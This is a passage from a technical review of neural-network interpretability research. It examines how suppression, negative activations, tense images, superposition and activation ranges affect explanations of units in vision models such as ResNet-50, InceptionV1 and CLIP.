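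Most of this difference probably comes from the patches hiding part of the image and adding evidence for other classes, rather than from suppression. Eight patches of 48 × 48 pixels cover 37 per cent of an image, and they show real objects. If a photograph scores 10 for "Border Collie" and 7 for "Leonberger", pasted pieces of Leonberger that add 5 to the second score change the label without lowering the first.

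Hesse and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without letting any unit's activation rise above its value on the original image. This is the fairer test of suppression because it removes the new evidence that the patches add and leaves only the decreases. The random patches still control for decreases caused by covering part of the photograph. The label changed for 8.2 per cent of images with the least activating patches and 3.5 per cent with random ones.

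The difference of 4.7 percentage points is small but unlikely to be chance, since the test covered tens of thousands of images. It could underestimate the effect, because the patches targeted only one unit per image and several units usually support a prediction. But the patches may also have lowered many other units, and any of those decreases could have changed the label. Lowering only the targeted unit, by the same amount the patches lower it, would show how much its own suppression matters.

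### Why logical NOT labels had no effect

The researchers also tested the logical labels that Mu and Andreas proposed in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". If NOT meant suppression, pasting in patches of the negated concept should lower the unit's activation. But among units with such labels in VGG19, the mean activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random patches. In ResNet-50, both means were 0.15.

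The way the method scores a formula explains this. The method marks the places where a unit's values are in their top 0.5 per cent, then searches for the formula that best matches those places in an image dataset with every pixel labelled. The score is the number of pixels covered by both the marked places and the formula, divided by the number covered by at least one of them.

Suppose the unit marks 100 pixels, and the dataset has 300 pixels of water, 90 of them marked. "Water" scores 90/310, or 0.29. If 120 of the water pixels are blue and only 10 of those are marked, "water AND NOT blue" covers 180 pixels, 80 of them marked, and scores 80/200, or 0.40. The longer formula scores higher whether blue water drives the unit's activation far below zero or leaves it just under the threshold.

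So a NOT means that a concept rarely occurs where the unit's values are highest. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that the original formulas describe only those highest values, and extend the method to other ranges of activation. The resulting description is fuller but still correlational. The formula also may not be the best match. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found that when concepts overlap, the usual search missed the highest-scoring formula in 10 to 40 per cent of cases. AND NOT has an effect only when concepts overlap, because it removes pixels that carry both labels.

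Mu and Andreas warn against treating their labels as causal proof. A patch in the corner is an imperfect test of these labels. "Water AND NOT blue" is about the colour of the water, which a blue square in the corner doesn't change. Mu and Andreas ran a closer test by recolouring the water in a picture of a swimming hole, and several networks changed their prediction to "grotto". Suppression by blue would produce this change, but blue water could also be direct evidence for a grotto.

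In some cases a NOT label would describe the effect backwards. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied directions in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and found some that are active everywhere in an image except on a particular object, such as a rabbit. A method that compares positions within an image would label such a direction "NOT rabbit". But when they removed the rabbit, the activity in the rest of the image vanished. Adding a rabbit therefore raises the direction's overall activation, even though activation stays low on the rabbit.

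### Suppression by similar classes

Suppression by a closely related class, as with the Border Collie and the Leonberger in ResNet-50, could make a classifier more robust. If something hides a Border Collie's snout, the absence of Leonberger features still helps to identify the breed. Hesse and colleagues used attribution to find the units with such pairs. They averaged each unit's positive contribution to a class over that class's validation images and kept units that supplied at least 5 per cent of the total.

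The evidence for the pattern is mostly visual, and the illustrations show only three hand-picked patches out of eight for each unit. The researchers also published all eight patches for two of the three units, and these show several concepts. A unit that responds negatively to both a related breed and some unrelated objects is less specialized than the selected patches suggest.

As a further check, they had ResNet-50 classify the patches. For each of the three units, at least one patch received the label of a related class: eft (a young newt), German shepherd and squirrel monkey. The dog result could easily arise by chance. If one random patch in ten shows a dog, at least one patch in a set of eight will show one 57 per cent of the time.

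Pasting could provide a better test if researchers chose Leonberger photographs by class label rather than by activation, and compared their effect on the Border Collie unit with the effects of other dogs and of cars. An image generator could add the second dog to a photograph without the hard edges of a pasted square. *LINE* (2026) uses a generator to do the reverse. It removes the object that a ResNet-50 unit's label names, such as a barometer, keeps the rest of the scene, and measures how far the unit's activation falls.

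### Coloured patches in skin-lesion images

In one experiment, the researchers knew the suppressing concept in advance. ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs used to train classifiers to recognize cancer. In the version used in *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), 48 per cent of the benign images contain colourful patches, which have nothing to do with the lesion. Networks still learn to use the patches, and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that this lowers accuracy on benign images without a patch.

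Hesse and colleagues added a synthetic patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one, so the patch perfectly predicted the label. A network can use such a patch to raise the "benign" output or to lower the "malignant" output. The usual correction adds a penalty during training when the patch receives a high attribution score for the correct output, which is always "benign" because only benign images have patches. The extended version also penalizes the patch's attribution for the "malignant" output.

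| Training | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| presence only | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The accuracies are averages over five training runs. With the bias reversed, so that only malignant images have patches, correcting for absence as well as presence raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.59. Correcting for both also helped when only half of the training images had the bias (0.46 to 0.64), and helped less in a vision transformer (0.56 to 0.60).

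This test avoids the selection problem of the ImageNet tests, because nobody chose the coloured patches for their low activations. It also allowed a check on the pasting method. Adding a patch in the same way as in the training data lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73, while pasting lowered it to −0.98. Both results show suppression, but the drop was over a third larger with pasting, so the drops measured in the ImageNet experiments may also be too large.

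The correction is incomplete. Adding a patch to malignant images still lowers the corrected network's accuracy on them from 0.88 to 0.43. On images without patches, the network matches one trained without the bias, at 0.81, and the researchers consider it largely debiased.

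## Why ReLU makes large negative values hard to interpret

A pasted patch lowers the activation of a unit that the rest of the photograph excites, but a minimizing image contains nothing that excites the unit. The optimizer pushes the pre-activation down, perhaps to −5 or perhaps to −500, and a ReLU turns both values into zero. Hamblin and colleagues object to minimizing images for this reason. Training doesn't directly push a unit to become very negative, so an image that makes it very negative may show a by-product of training.

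### Why training stops at zero

Training changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the network's error. Suppose a snout detector wrongly outputs 0.4 for a picture of a teapot. If this makes the classification worse, training adjusts the weights so that z, the unit's value before the ReLU, falls. After a few updates, z might be −0.05. The slope of the ReLU is now zero, so the teapot no longer affects the unit's weights, and training on it does not push z further down to, say, −5.

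Large negative values arise anyway, because the unit uses the same weights on every image. If some carpets add 30 to the snout detector's z, a negative weight on a carpet feature can cancel this by contributing −30. When that feature appears without anything that excites the unit, z is −30, even though the −30 is useful only on images where there is something to cancel. The optimizer can push z even lower by filling the receptive field with the suppressing feature at a strength that no photograph reaches.

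This also means that a minimizing image can feature a suppressor that doesn't affect the unit's output. For example, feature A might contribute −40 but appear only in images that don't excite the unit, while feature B contributes −6 and often appears alongside an excitation of 5. The minimizing image would mostly show A, even though removing the negative weight on A would never change the unit's output. Removing the one on B would often make the unit fire when it shouldn't.

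The objection applies only when a ReLU comes directly after the unit. It doesn't apply in networks with other activation functions, or at the end of each ResNet-50 block, where the network adds an earlier layer's values before applying the ReLU. If the earlier layer's value is 50, a unit value of −1 gives 49 after the ReLU, while −100 gives 0. Hesse and colleagues took their layer-by-layer measurements in ResNet-50 just before this addition.

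### Two units that can't both be positive

An experiment on pairs of units gives some evidence that training mainly shapes what gets through the ReLU. In *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) tested which combinations of values two InceptionV1 units can have at once. They treated each combination as an angle on a circle, with one unit on each axis, and synthesized images for 60 evenly spaced angles. At 45 degrees both units should be equally positive, and at 225 degrees equally negative. They repeated the synthesis five times for each angle, starting from different noise.

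Gratings (parallel stripes) of opposite orientations excite the two units in conv2d2 whose activations on ImageNet were most strongly anti-correlated. In a test of this pair, the search could make either unit positive while the other was negative, or make both negative, but it largely failed to make both positive.

The restriction applies only when both values are positive and so pass through the ReLU. If one unit were the other with its sign flipped, making both negative would be equally impossible. The researchers suggest that the network learned during training to prevent both units from firing together because that would cause errors in later layers. This is only one pair, though, and they found other anti-correlated pairs without this restriction.

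### Images that excite and suppress a unit at once

If negative weights exist to stop a unit from firing wrongly, they serve that purpose on images that would otherwise make it fire. Hamblin and colleagues therefore propose studying maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly suppress the same unit, leaving its total near zero. A ranking by activation would place these images in the middle, among thousands that have no effect on the unit.

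Finding them requires splitting the unit's value into what raised it and what lowered it. For each value aᵢ in some earlier layer, the attribution is the value times the gradient:

attributionᵢ = aᵢ · ∂z/∂aᵢ

The gradient measures how much z would change if aᵢ rose slightly, and multiplying by aᵢ accounts for how active the earlier unit is on this image. E+ and E− are the sums of the positive and negative attributions. If the method works, they add up to roughly z.

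Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 1 and −3 on three earlier units, p, q and s, and no bias. The gradients are then the weights. The last column of the table gives the unit's output if the weight of −3 were zero.

| Image | p, q, s | E+ | E− | z | Output | Output without suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excitation only | 3, 2, 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| suppression only | 0, 0, 3 | 0 | −9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
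| neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tense | 3, 2, 3 | 8 | −9 | −1 | 0 | 8 |

The second image has the lowest pre-activation, but the negative weight doesn't change its output. The tense image has a pre-activation of only −1, but without the negative weight its output would be 8 instead of 0.

The method is part of a broader argument about how networks build features. Explanations of circuits often describe a feature as a sum of parts, such as a rabbit made of ears, legs and eyes. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue that this is incomplete because about half of the weights in a typical network are negative. They theorize that inhibition lets a network build many different selective features. Two units could share the same positive weights but detect different things because their negative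 weights rule out different inputs that nearly match. The paper reports that the results of disabling inhibitory connections supported this theory.

### When the attributions add up

Hamblin and colleagues checked whether the attributions sum to the unit's value. The sum holds well enough for hidden layers of InceptionV1, but it fails when the earlier layer is the pixels or one of the very first layers, and in networks with batch normalization.

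Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, explain why. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the output, and more generally f(kx) = k·f(x) for any positive k. Taking the derivative with respect to k at k = 1 gives

f(x) = ∇f(x) · x

so gradient times input recovers the output exactly. Biases break this. If z = 2x − 1 and x = 3, then z is 5 but gradient times input is 6. The missing −1 is the bias. For a deep network, the full equation is

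f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

where b lists every bias between the input and the output. The further back the attributions go, the more biases they leave out, and the pixels are as far back as possible.

Batch normalization subtracts a stored average from each channel's value and divides the result by the channel's typical spread. If the value is 5, the average 4 and the spread 1, the output is 1, but gradient times value is 5 because it omits the stored average, which acts as a bias of −4. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

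Another normalization step may contribute to the failure in InceptionV1's first layers. Local response normalization divides each value by a quantity that grows with the values of neighbouring channels, so doubling the inputs does not double the outputs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* also reports that Lucent's PyTorch copy of the network implemented this step slightly differently, which significantly changed the model's behaviour, so attributions from an uncorrected copy may describe a somewhat different network.

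Even where the sum is accurate, the formulas miss two kinds of suppression. The first occurs in units that a bias holds above zero. If z = b − s, with b = 3 and s = 3, the suppressor cancels all of the unit's positive input, but E+ is 0 because the bias doesn't come from an earlier unit, so the image looks like suppression only. The black-and-white detectors in mixed3a could have this problem because they have hardly any large positive weights. Adding the bias terms from the full equation to E+ and E− would correct it.

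The other problem arises when a ReLU lies between the earlier layer and the unit, as in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. Suppose an intermediate unit computes ReLU(p − s) and passes the result on with a weight of 1. If p = 3 and s = 2, the attributions are 3 and −2. If s rises to 4, the intermediate unit's output and gradient drop to zero, and so do both attributions. The image now counts as neither exciting nor suppressing the unit, even though the suppression is stronger.

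### Curve detector 379

Hamblin and colleagues use unit 379 in mixed3b, the curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues studied, as their worked example. A curve in the unit's preferred orientation mostly excites it, an opposing curve mostly suppresses it, and an empty patch does neither. All three fit on a single scale from high to low, so the split into E+ and E− adds little except to distinguish an empty patch from one where excitation and suppression cancel out.

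In some tense patches, the excitation and suppression come from different places. For example, a preferred curve on the left of the patch might raise the unit's activation while an opposing curve on the right lowers it. An ordinary attribution map, which gives each position one score, would show a positive area next to a negative one.

In other patches, positive and negative contributions come from the same position. Where two curves cross, earlier detectors for both orientations can be active at one position. If one contributes 6 and the other −6, an attribution map that sums the channels at each position shows zero, the same as for a blank wall. Separating positive from negative attributions before summing keeps them from canceling out.

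The negative weights could have two functions, depending on where the suppression comes from. Suppression from a different place than the preferred curve can reject a larger shape that merely contains the curve, while suppression from the same place can reject a local pattern that would otherwise partly match, such as a texture with arcs of every orientation.

### Showing the two parts separately

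Hamblin and colleagues visualize E+ and E− with what they call +/− attribution inversions, since knowing that E+ is 8 and E− is −9 doesn't reveal what the image contains. From a single tense photograph, they synthesize one image for the positive attributions, showing what excited the unit, and another for the negative attributions, showing what suppressed it.

Unlike a minimizing image, the picture of the suppressing part starts from an actual image. It shows what lowered the unit in that image, when there was something to cancel. Feature B from the earlier example, with its contribution of −6, could appear in this picture even though the minimizing image leaves it out. The picture still depends on the regularizer, as any synthesized picture does, and a blurry or strange result doesn't mean the suppression was weak.

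The paper's second technique, the attribution atlas, gives an overview of the ways images excite and suppress one unit. Unlike the older activation atlas, it keeps only what matters to the chosen unit. It can also separate images that a ranking by activation would place side by side. For example, two photographs might both give −1, one because it is nearly empty and the other because the effects of a dog's fur and a page of text cancel out. The atlas can also show that a unit has several unrelated suppressors, whereas a single minimizing image tends to show the strongest one.

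### Suppression from irrelevant features

Superposition can produce large positive and negative attributions from features unrelated to the unit, so finding both doesn't prove that the network is rejecting a near miss.

For example, suppose a hidden layer has only two units to represent three features, A, B and C. Usually at most one of the features is present. The layer represents A as (1, 0), B as (1, 1) and C as (0, 1). The next layer contains an A detector that subtracts the second hidden unit's activation from the first's.

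| Feature present | Hidden values | E+ | E− | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

After the ReLU, the detector fires only for A, as intended. But B looks like a tense image and C like a suppressor, even though neither needs to resemble A or be confused with it. With three hidden units, one per feature, the detector could have a single weight of 1 on the unit for A, and B and C would have no attributions.

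Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this effect in toy networks that compute absolute values and XOR. The two tasks make a useful contrast. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which needs no negative weights on the hidden units. XOR does need them in a simple ReLU network. One solution is

ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

When both inputs are 1, this gives 2 − 2 = 0. The tension is necessary here, because without the second term the output would be 2. When the researchers made several copies of a task share too few hidden units, irrelevant features also began to excite and suppress the outputs. In the absolute-value network, this kind of suppression can't be part of the task, so it must come from the shortage of units.

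In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the weights behind such effects interference weights, meaning connections between two features that exist only because the features share space. They describe their results as very preliminary. They trained a toy model to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, twice, from different random starts. The useful weights were positive both times, but the interference weights from one run were unrelated to those from the other. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights wouldn't remove the interference.

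One of their variations divided the features into two sets that never appeared together. Weights between the two sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is likely because a large negative weight does no harm if there is never any excitation for it to cancel. Optimizing an image to minimize a unit's activation favors the largest negative effects, so it would favor these connections.

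Comparing separately trained networks could help identify which negative weights come from interference in real vision models. High-low frequency detectors have nearly symmetric positive and negative weights in several different networks, and interference would be unlikely to produce the same arrangement each time. The minimizing image of unit 484 in mixed4d, which appears to show eyes, has not been tested in a comparable way.

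Sparse autoencoders can partly solve this problem. In the three-feature code, the direction for B is (1, 1), and its total effect on the A detector is 1 − 1 = 0, so attributing to directions instead of units would remove B's false tension. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, and a sparse autoencoder splits it mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. The double-curve feature shrinks when the autoencoder has to use fewer features at a time, so it may be a failure of the method. Even with the right directions, C would still have an effect of −1 on the A detector, because that connection is an interference weight between correctly identified features.

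### The same images for different units

If tense images show what each unit has to reject, different units should have different tense images. A dog detector would need to reject wolves, for example, and a guitar detector would need to reject violins. Hamblin and colleagues tested this with an image uniqueness score, U, which measures how much the images with the highest attributions differ between units. Ten units with ten such images each would have 100 distinct images in total if they shared none, and only ten if they shared them all.

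In the deep layers of InceptionV1, many units share high-attribution images. The researchers connect this with superposition, because an image that activates many overlapping features will excite and suppress many units for reasons unrelated to what those units detect.

Suppose an image activates 100 earlier units, each with a value of 1, and a later unit gives each of them a random weight of 1 or −1. On average, E+ is 50 and E− is −50, and their sum usually falls within 20 of zero. With 400 active units, the averages are 200 and −200, and the sum usually falls within 40 of zero. An image that activates many earlier units is therefore tense for almost any later unit, even an untrained one, and the images that activate the most units will be at the top of every later unit's list.

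A high E+ and a strongly negative E− are not enough to show that suppression serves a purpose. A fairer ranking would compare each image's tension for the real unit with its tension after randomly reassigning the unit's weights. An image that stands out only with the real weights is more likely to show something the unit learned to reject. Checking the images by hand for a common subject would also help, but busy images contain so much that a viewer can usually find one.

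### What pasted patches say about the objection

Hesse and colleagues' pasting experiments partly answer the objection, because the least activating patches lowered the activation of units that photographs were already exciting. Their construction of an encoded absence also needs positive input, for the same reason that a tense image needs a large E+.

The drop hardly depended on how strongly the photographs excited the unit. In VGG19, the least activating patches lowered the average by about 1.73 more than random patches did, whether the researchers used the 50, 100 or 200 most activating images. This would make sense if a suppressor subtracts a fixed amount from the unit, but also if each patch lowers only the positions it covers, in which case no position is tense. Predictions still changed slightly when no unit could rise, which suggests that at least some of the suppression reaches the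 output.

The negative end is therefore useful as a list of possible suppressors, each of which needs to be tested on images that excite the unit. The size of a negative value is much less informative. If a suppressor never appears alongside an excitation above 30, a contribution of −30 is enough to bring the unit's output to zero, and −300 does no more. So a unit whose minimizing image reaches −900 doesn't necessarily rely on suppression more than one whose image reaches −90.

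How much a suppressor matters depends on how often it occurs together with excitation. Researchers could measure its effect directly by removing its negative contribution on every image in a dataset and recording how much the unit's output after the ReLU rises. In the example with p, q and s, the output would not rise for the image with the lowest pre-activation, and it would rise by 8 for the tense image.

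## What exemplars from the whole activation range show

A unit's minimizing and maximizing images mark the two ends of its activation range, and most photographs produce activations far from both. For unit 492 in mixed4a, *Feature Visualization* shows six kinds of picture from across the range. From low to high, they are an image optimized for negative activation, the dataset examples with the lowest activations, slightly negative examples, slightly positive examples, the examples with the highest activations, and an image optimized for positive activation.

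The four middle groups are real photographs that let a reader check whether the content changes gradually. If the highest examples show buildings, the top of the range is a fair guide to the rest if the slightly positive examples show windows or brickwork, but not if they show something unrelated.

The display has only a few images in each group, and the article gives no numerical limits for "slightly". A useful limit would differ from unit to unit. For example, the curve detector, unit 379 in mixed3b, has an average pre-activation far below zero, so its "slightly negative" examples are images that nearly activate it, not images that mildly suppress it.

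### Labelling images band by band

Cammarata and colleagues, and later Goh and colleagues, quantified this kind of display. They drew equal numbers of images from activation bands of equal width, labelled the images blind, and calculated the share of images with each label in each band.

The share estimates P(label | activation), the probability that an image in that activation band has that label. If 30 of the 40 images in a band show a curve, the estimate is 0.75, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

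*Curve Detectors* reports that the patches for unit 379 change gradually as activation falls. The highest bands mostly contain curves that have roughly the unit's preferred orientation and cross most of the image's width. Weakly positive patches tend to show imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat, slightly turned, or interrupted by an angle. Patches around zero show straight lines and some curves turned by about 45 degrees, and patches with lower activations show the opposing curves. The patches between the extremes look like intermediate cases, which is good evidence that one visual property, orientation, varies across most of the range.

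Activations near zero are the hardest to interpret, because a label for a whole patch doesn't distinguish a patch with nothing relevant to the unit from one whose excitatory and inhibitory features cancel out.

A high P(label | activation) in the top band means that strong activations reliably indicate a curve, but most curves may still fail to activate the unit strongly. Suppose the dataset has a million patches. Unit 379 fires on 11 per cent of them and is silent on the other 890,000. If the labeller calls 1 per cent of the silent patches curves, partly by mistake, that makes 8,900. If 1,000 patches make the unit fire strongly and 95 per cent of them show curves, that adds only 950. Fewer than a tenth of the patches labelled "curve" would then activate the unit strongly, and a small labelling error could be the main reason. Cammarata and colleagues left out a precision-recall curve because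 of this problem.

To find out how a unit responds to curves in general, researchers have to collect or draw many curves first, then record the unit's activation for each one. Goh and colleagues used the same method on CLIP's Trump unit, recording its activations for photographs of public figures.

### Equal-width bands and percentiles

Percentile bands are the obvious alternative to bands of equal width. Each contains the same number of images, however wide a range of activations it covers. The two methods give very different views of a unit whose high values are rare, such as unit 379. Its positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the number of images falls by the same factor with each equal step up the scale.

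If a million images activate a unit and their activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the highest activation will be about 14.

| | Ten bands of equal width | Ten bands of equal count |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 0 to 1.4, about 753,000 images | 0 to 0.1, 100,000 images |
| Highest band | 12.6 to 14, about 3 images | 2.3 to 14, 100,000 images |

The highest percentile band covers more than 80 per cent of the range, but nearly all its images lie close to its lower edge. Only about 1 per cent of them have activations above 7. A random sample of 20 images from this band would include such an image about one time in six, so a researcher could easily miss content that appears only above 7. With equal-width bands, half of the sample would have activations above 7, but three quarters of the images would fall into a single band, which would hide any differences among them.

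Percentile bins are therefore better for learning what a unit does on typical images, and equal-width bins are better for learning what a given level of activation indicates. The choice matters just as much below zero, because the lowest values are also rare.

### Which images supply most of the activation

Neither method shows how much each part of the range contributes to what the unit passes on. One estimate multiplies each activation by how often it occurs. Suppose a unit has strong activations on a few images, moderate ones on many more, and none on the rest:

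| Group | Share of images | Average activation (standard deviations) | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.1% | 30 | 0.03 |
| medium | 10% | 2 | 0.20 |
| rest | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |

The unit's mean activation is 0.23, and 0.20 of that, or about 87 per cent, comes from the medium group. The top exemplars all come from the strong group, which contributes the other 13 per cent, so a researcher who looks only at them sees nothing from the medium group.

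*Curve Detectors* applies the same calculation to unit 379, weighting each patch by its activation. Patches labelled as curves or imperfect curves supply 55 per cent of the total. An ordinary plot of how often each value occurs can understate the importance of the unit's selectivity for curves, because strong activations are too rare to see on it.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45 per cent to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. They visualized the earlier units that influenced unit 379 on such patches and found subtle curves in many of them. The labeller could easily have missed these, because after hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages and couldn't tell faint curves from illusions. But this check is weaker than the blind labelling, because anyone who knows that a patch activated a curve detector will look for a curve in it, and because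 the visualizations combine features that excited the unit with features that inhibited it. Having a second person label the same patches blind would better show how much of the 45 per cent is labelling error.

Total activation also does not measure causal importance. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(a − 5), where a is the activation in the table, and every image has its group's average activation. The later unit outputs 25 for the strong group and 0 for the medium one, so the medium images have no effect on it, although they supplied 87 per cent of the activation. Pooling steps that keep only the largest values also favour strong activations. But a medium activation could decide the outcome when two classes are nearly tied. Measuring importance requires changing the unit's activation and recording how the output changes.

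### How much of a unit's effect the top images cover

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured what share of a ResNet-50 channel's total effect came from the images that activated it most. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. The loss is lower when the network gives the correct class a higher probability. They expressed both changes as fractions of their totals over the dataset and averaged them.

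| Images included, from the highest activation down | First layer | Last stage | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each top image has more effect than an average one, about ten times as much for the top 100 in the last stage, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. Some popular methods for naming units use only the top 15 or the top 100 images, so they describe the part of the range responsible for 0.3 or 1.5 per cent of the effect.

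These shares need some care, because the calculation ignores whether a change made the prediction better or worse. Predictions also change most easily on images that the network classifies with low confidence, so part of the effect outside the top group may come from that low confidence and not from anything the unit detects in those images. Still, the top tenth of images covers less than a third of the average channel's effect, so low confidence would have to explain a great deal of the remainder for the top exemplars to be as important as is usually assumed.

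### When medium and strong activations differ in content

For the curve detector, images in the middle of the range are mostly weaker versions of the top ones, so ignoring them would do little harm. Goh and colleagues found that the mid-range images are not just weaker versions of the top ones for CLIP's East Africa unit. Images of weapons are among those that produce this unit's strongest negative activations.

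The unit's strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols, including maps, television networks and the endings of web addresses. Its medium activations, which are far more common, seem to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Of the units the researchers had studied closely, this was the first to show such a distinct change between medium and strong activations.

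The two kinds of content may differ in how much evidence they give. Almost every photograph of a person gives weak evidence about a region, while a flag is rare but nearly conclusive. If so, the unit has one subject throughout its range, and its activation reflects how certain the evidence is. This could be tested with a picture that combines several weak clues, such as clothing, buildings and landscape from the region, but contains no national symbol. If the activation measures evidence, it should approach the level that a flag produces.

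Whatever its cause, the difference matters in practice. Someone who saw only the top exemplars would call this unit a detector of national symbols and see little reason for concern. But on everyday photographs, it responds mostly to people's ethnicity, which is much more likely to lead to biased results.

CLIP's mental illness unit changes less, since the ordinary sadness in the middle of its range broadens the subject without replacing it.

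### A separate formula for each range

Hand labelling is too slow for whole layers. La Rosa and colleagues automated the search for content at different activation levels by extending the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas. For each unit, they collected the non-zero activations at all image positions and divided them into five ranges with k-means. For each range, they then searched for the formula of up to three concepts that best matched the places where the unit's activation fell in that range.

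They chose k-means over percentiles because a percentile boundary can split the activations that one concept causes between two ranges. The concept may then match neither range well enough to be found, or appear in both and crowd out other concepts. Using 10 or 15 ranges instead of five mostly repeated the same labels.

Searching five ranges would have been slow with the original method, which took over an hour per unit for the top range alone. La Rosa and colleagues first compute a quick upper limit on each formula's score and skip formulas that can't have the highest score. This cut the formulas they had to score fully from about 40,000 per unit to 129, and the time to under two minutes.

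In the last layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognize places, the lowest range usually got a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey". The same formulas appeared in every range of untrained networks, so the search returns them when activations have no meaningful pattern. La Rosa and colleagues call such ranges unspecialized. The table shows their share among 128 random units and compares these with units from a DenseNet161 layer without ReLU.

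| Unspecialized ranges | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, with ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161, without ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

In both networks, the activations closest to zero lack specific content. In DenseNet161, zero lies in the middle range, and the most negative activations are as likely to have a specific formula as the most positive ones. This is the broadest evidence so far that strongly negative values can be as interpretable as strongly positive ones.

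It doesn't carry over directly to units followed by a ReLU, and the formulas are still only correlational.

Within the positive range, La Rosa and colleagues report that the concepts often become more specific as the activation rises, with one unit matching streets in narrower and narrower contexts. They also note that weaker activations tend to surround the object that causes the strongest ones, so some of the general labels may have a less interesting explanation. If a tower activates a unit, positions just outside the tower may respond weakly because their receptive fields include part of it. Those positions overlap with sky, so the formula for the low range may include sky even if the unit doesn't respond to sky on its own.

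Other units change subject entirely, such as one that matches a windmill, a closet and an amusement park at different activation levels. When the researchers judged the formulas from all five ranges together, about 85 per cent of units were polysemantic, and the remaining 15 per cent had related concepts at every level. Mu and Andreas had found 31 per cent polysemantic when looking only at the highest activations. Some increase was inevitable, because five formulas can contain up to 15 concepts and a single unrelated one makes the unit count as polysemantic.

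La Rosa and colleagues tested whether the network uses each range of activations by masking one range at a time. Masking the lowest range changed the predictions for 9.7 per cent of images, and masking each of the others changed 11.6 to 13.8 per cent, so every range affects the output. But masking only the top 0.5 per cent of activations changed 12.9 per cent of predictions, about as many as masking a whole range, so a single high activation probably matters much more than a single low one.

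### One weighted list for the whole range

Five formulas per unit are hard to keep in mind. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit's whole range with one weighted sum:

activation ≈ w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + … + constant

Each P is the probability that the concept is in the image, taken from human labels or estimated by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The method fits the weights to 70 per cent of the images. It then builds a short list by adding one concept at a time, as long as each addition clearly improves the predictions on other images. The lists for ResNet-50's last stage average between four and five concepts.

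For unit 136 in that stage, the largest weights are 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled". Dividing the unit's positive range into eight bands of equal width shows snow and skiing at the top and dog-like animals lower down. Methods that use only the top images miss the dogs.

Oikarinen and Weng describe snow and dogs as distinct roles of the unit. But the two may be connected, since ImageNet has a dog sled class and its huskies often stand in snow. Comparing dogs on snow with dogs on grass would show whether the unit responds to dogs even without snow.

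The test of an explanation is how well a different SigLIP model can use it to predict the unit's activation on 10,000 new images. For ResNet-50's last stage, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. An explanation therefore accounts for only about 14 per cent (0.38 squared) of the variation in a typical unit's activation.

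A stricter test replaces the unit's activation with the prediction and measures how much the network's loss changes. A score of 1 means the replacement makes no difference, and 0 means it is no better than always using the unit's average. The new explanations scored 0.07 and the earlier ones at most 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the shortfall comes from the units themselves, which may have no simple description. If so, a list of subjects for the top, middle and bottom of a unit's range will usually be incomplete too.

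### What activations after the ReLU leave out

Hesse and colleagues point out that, in ReLU networks, linear explanations describe activations after the ReLU, where every negative value has become zero. The following example shows what this hides:

| Image | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| fur | 4 | 4 |
| blank wall | −0.1 | 0 |
| printed text | −5 | 0 |

A weighted sum fitted to the last column has a weight of 4 for fur and 0 for text. A weighted sum fitted to the middle column has a weight of 4.1 for fur and −4.9 for text, with a constant of −0.1. Only the second fit shows that text lowers the unit's value.

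Using pre-activations wouldn't be enough, because the search for a short list tries the concepts with the highest weights first and stops when adding more no longer helps. A concept with a weight of −4.9 would be ranked near the bottom. Ranking concepts by the absolute value of their weights would fix this.

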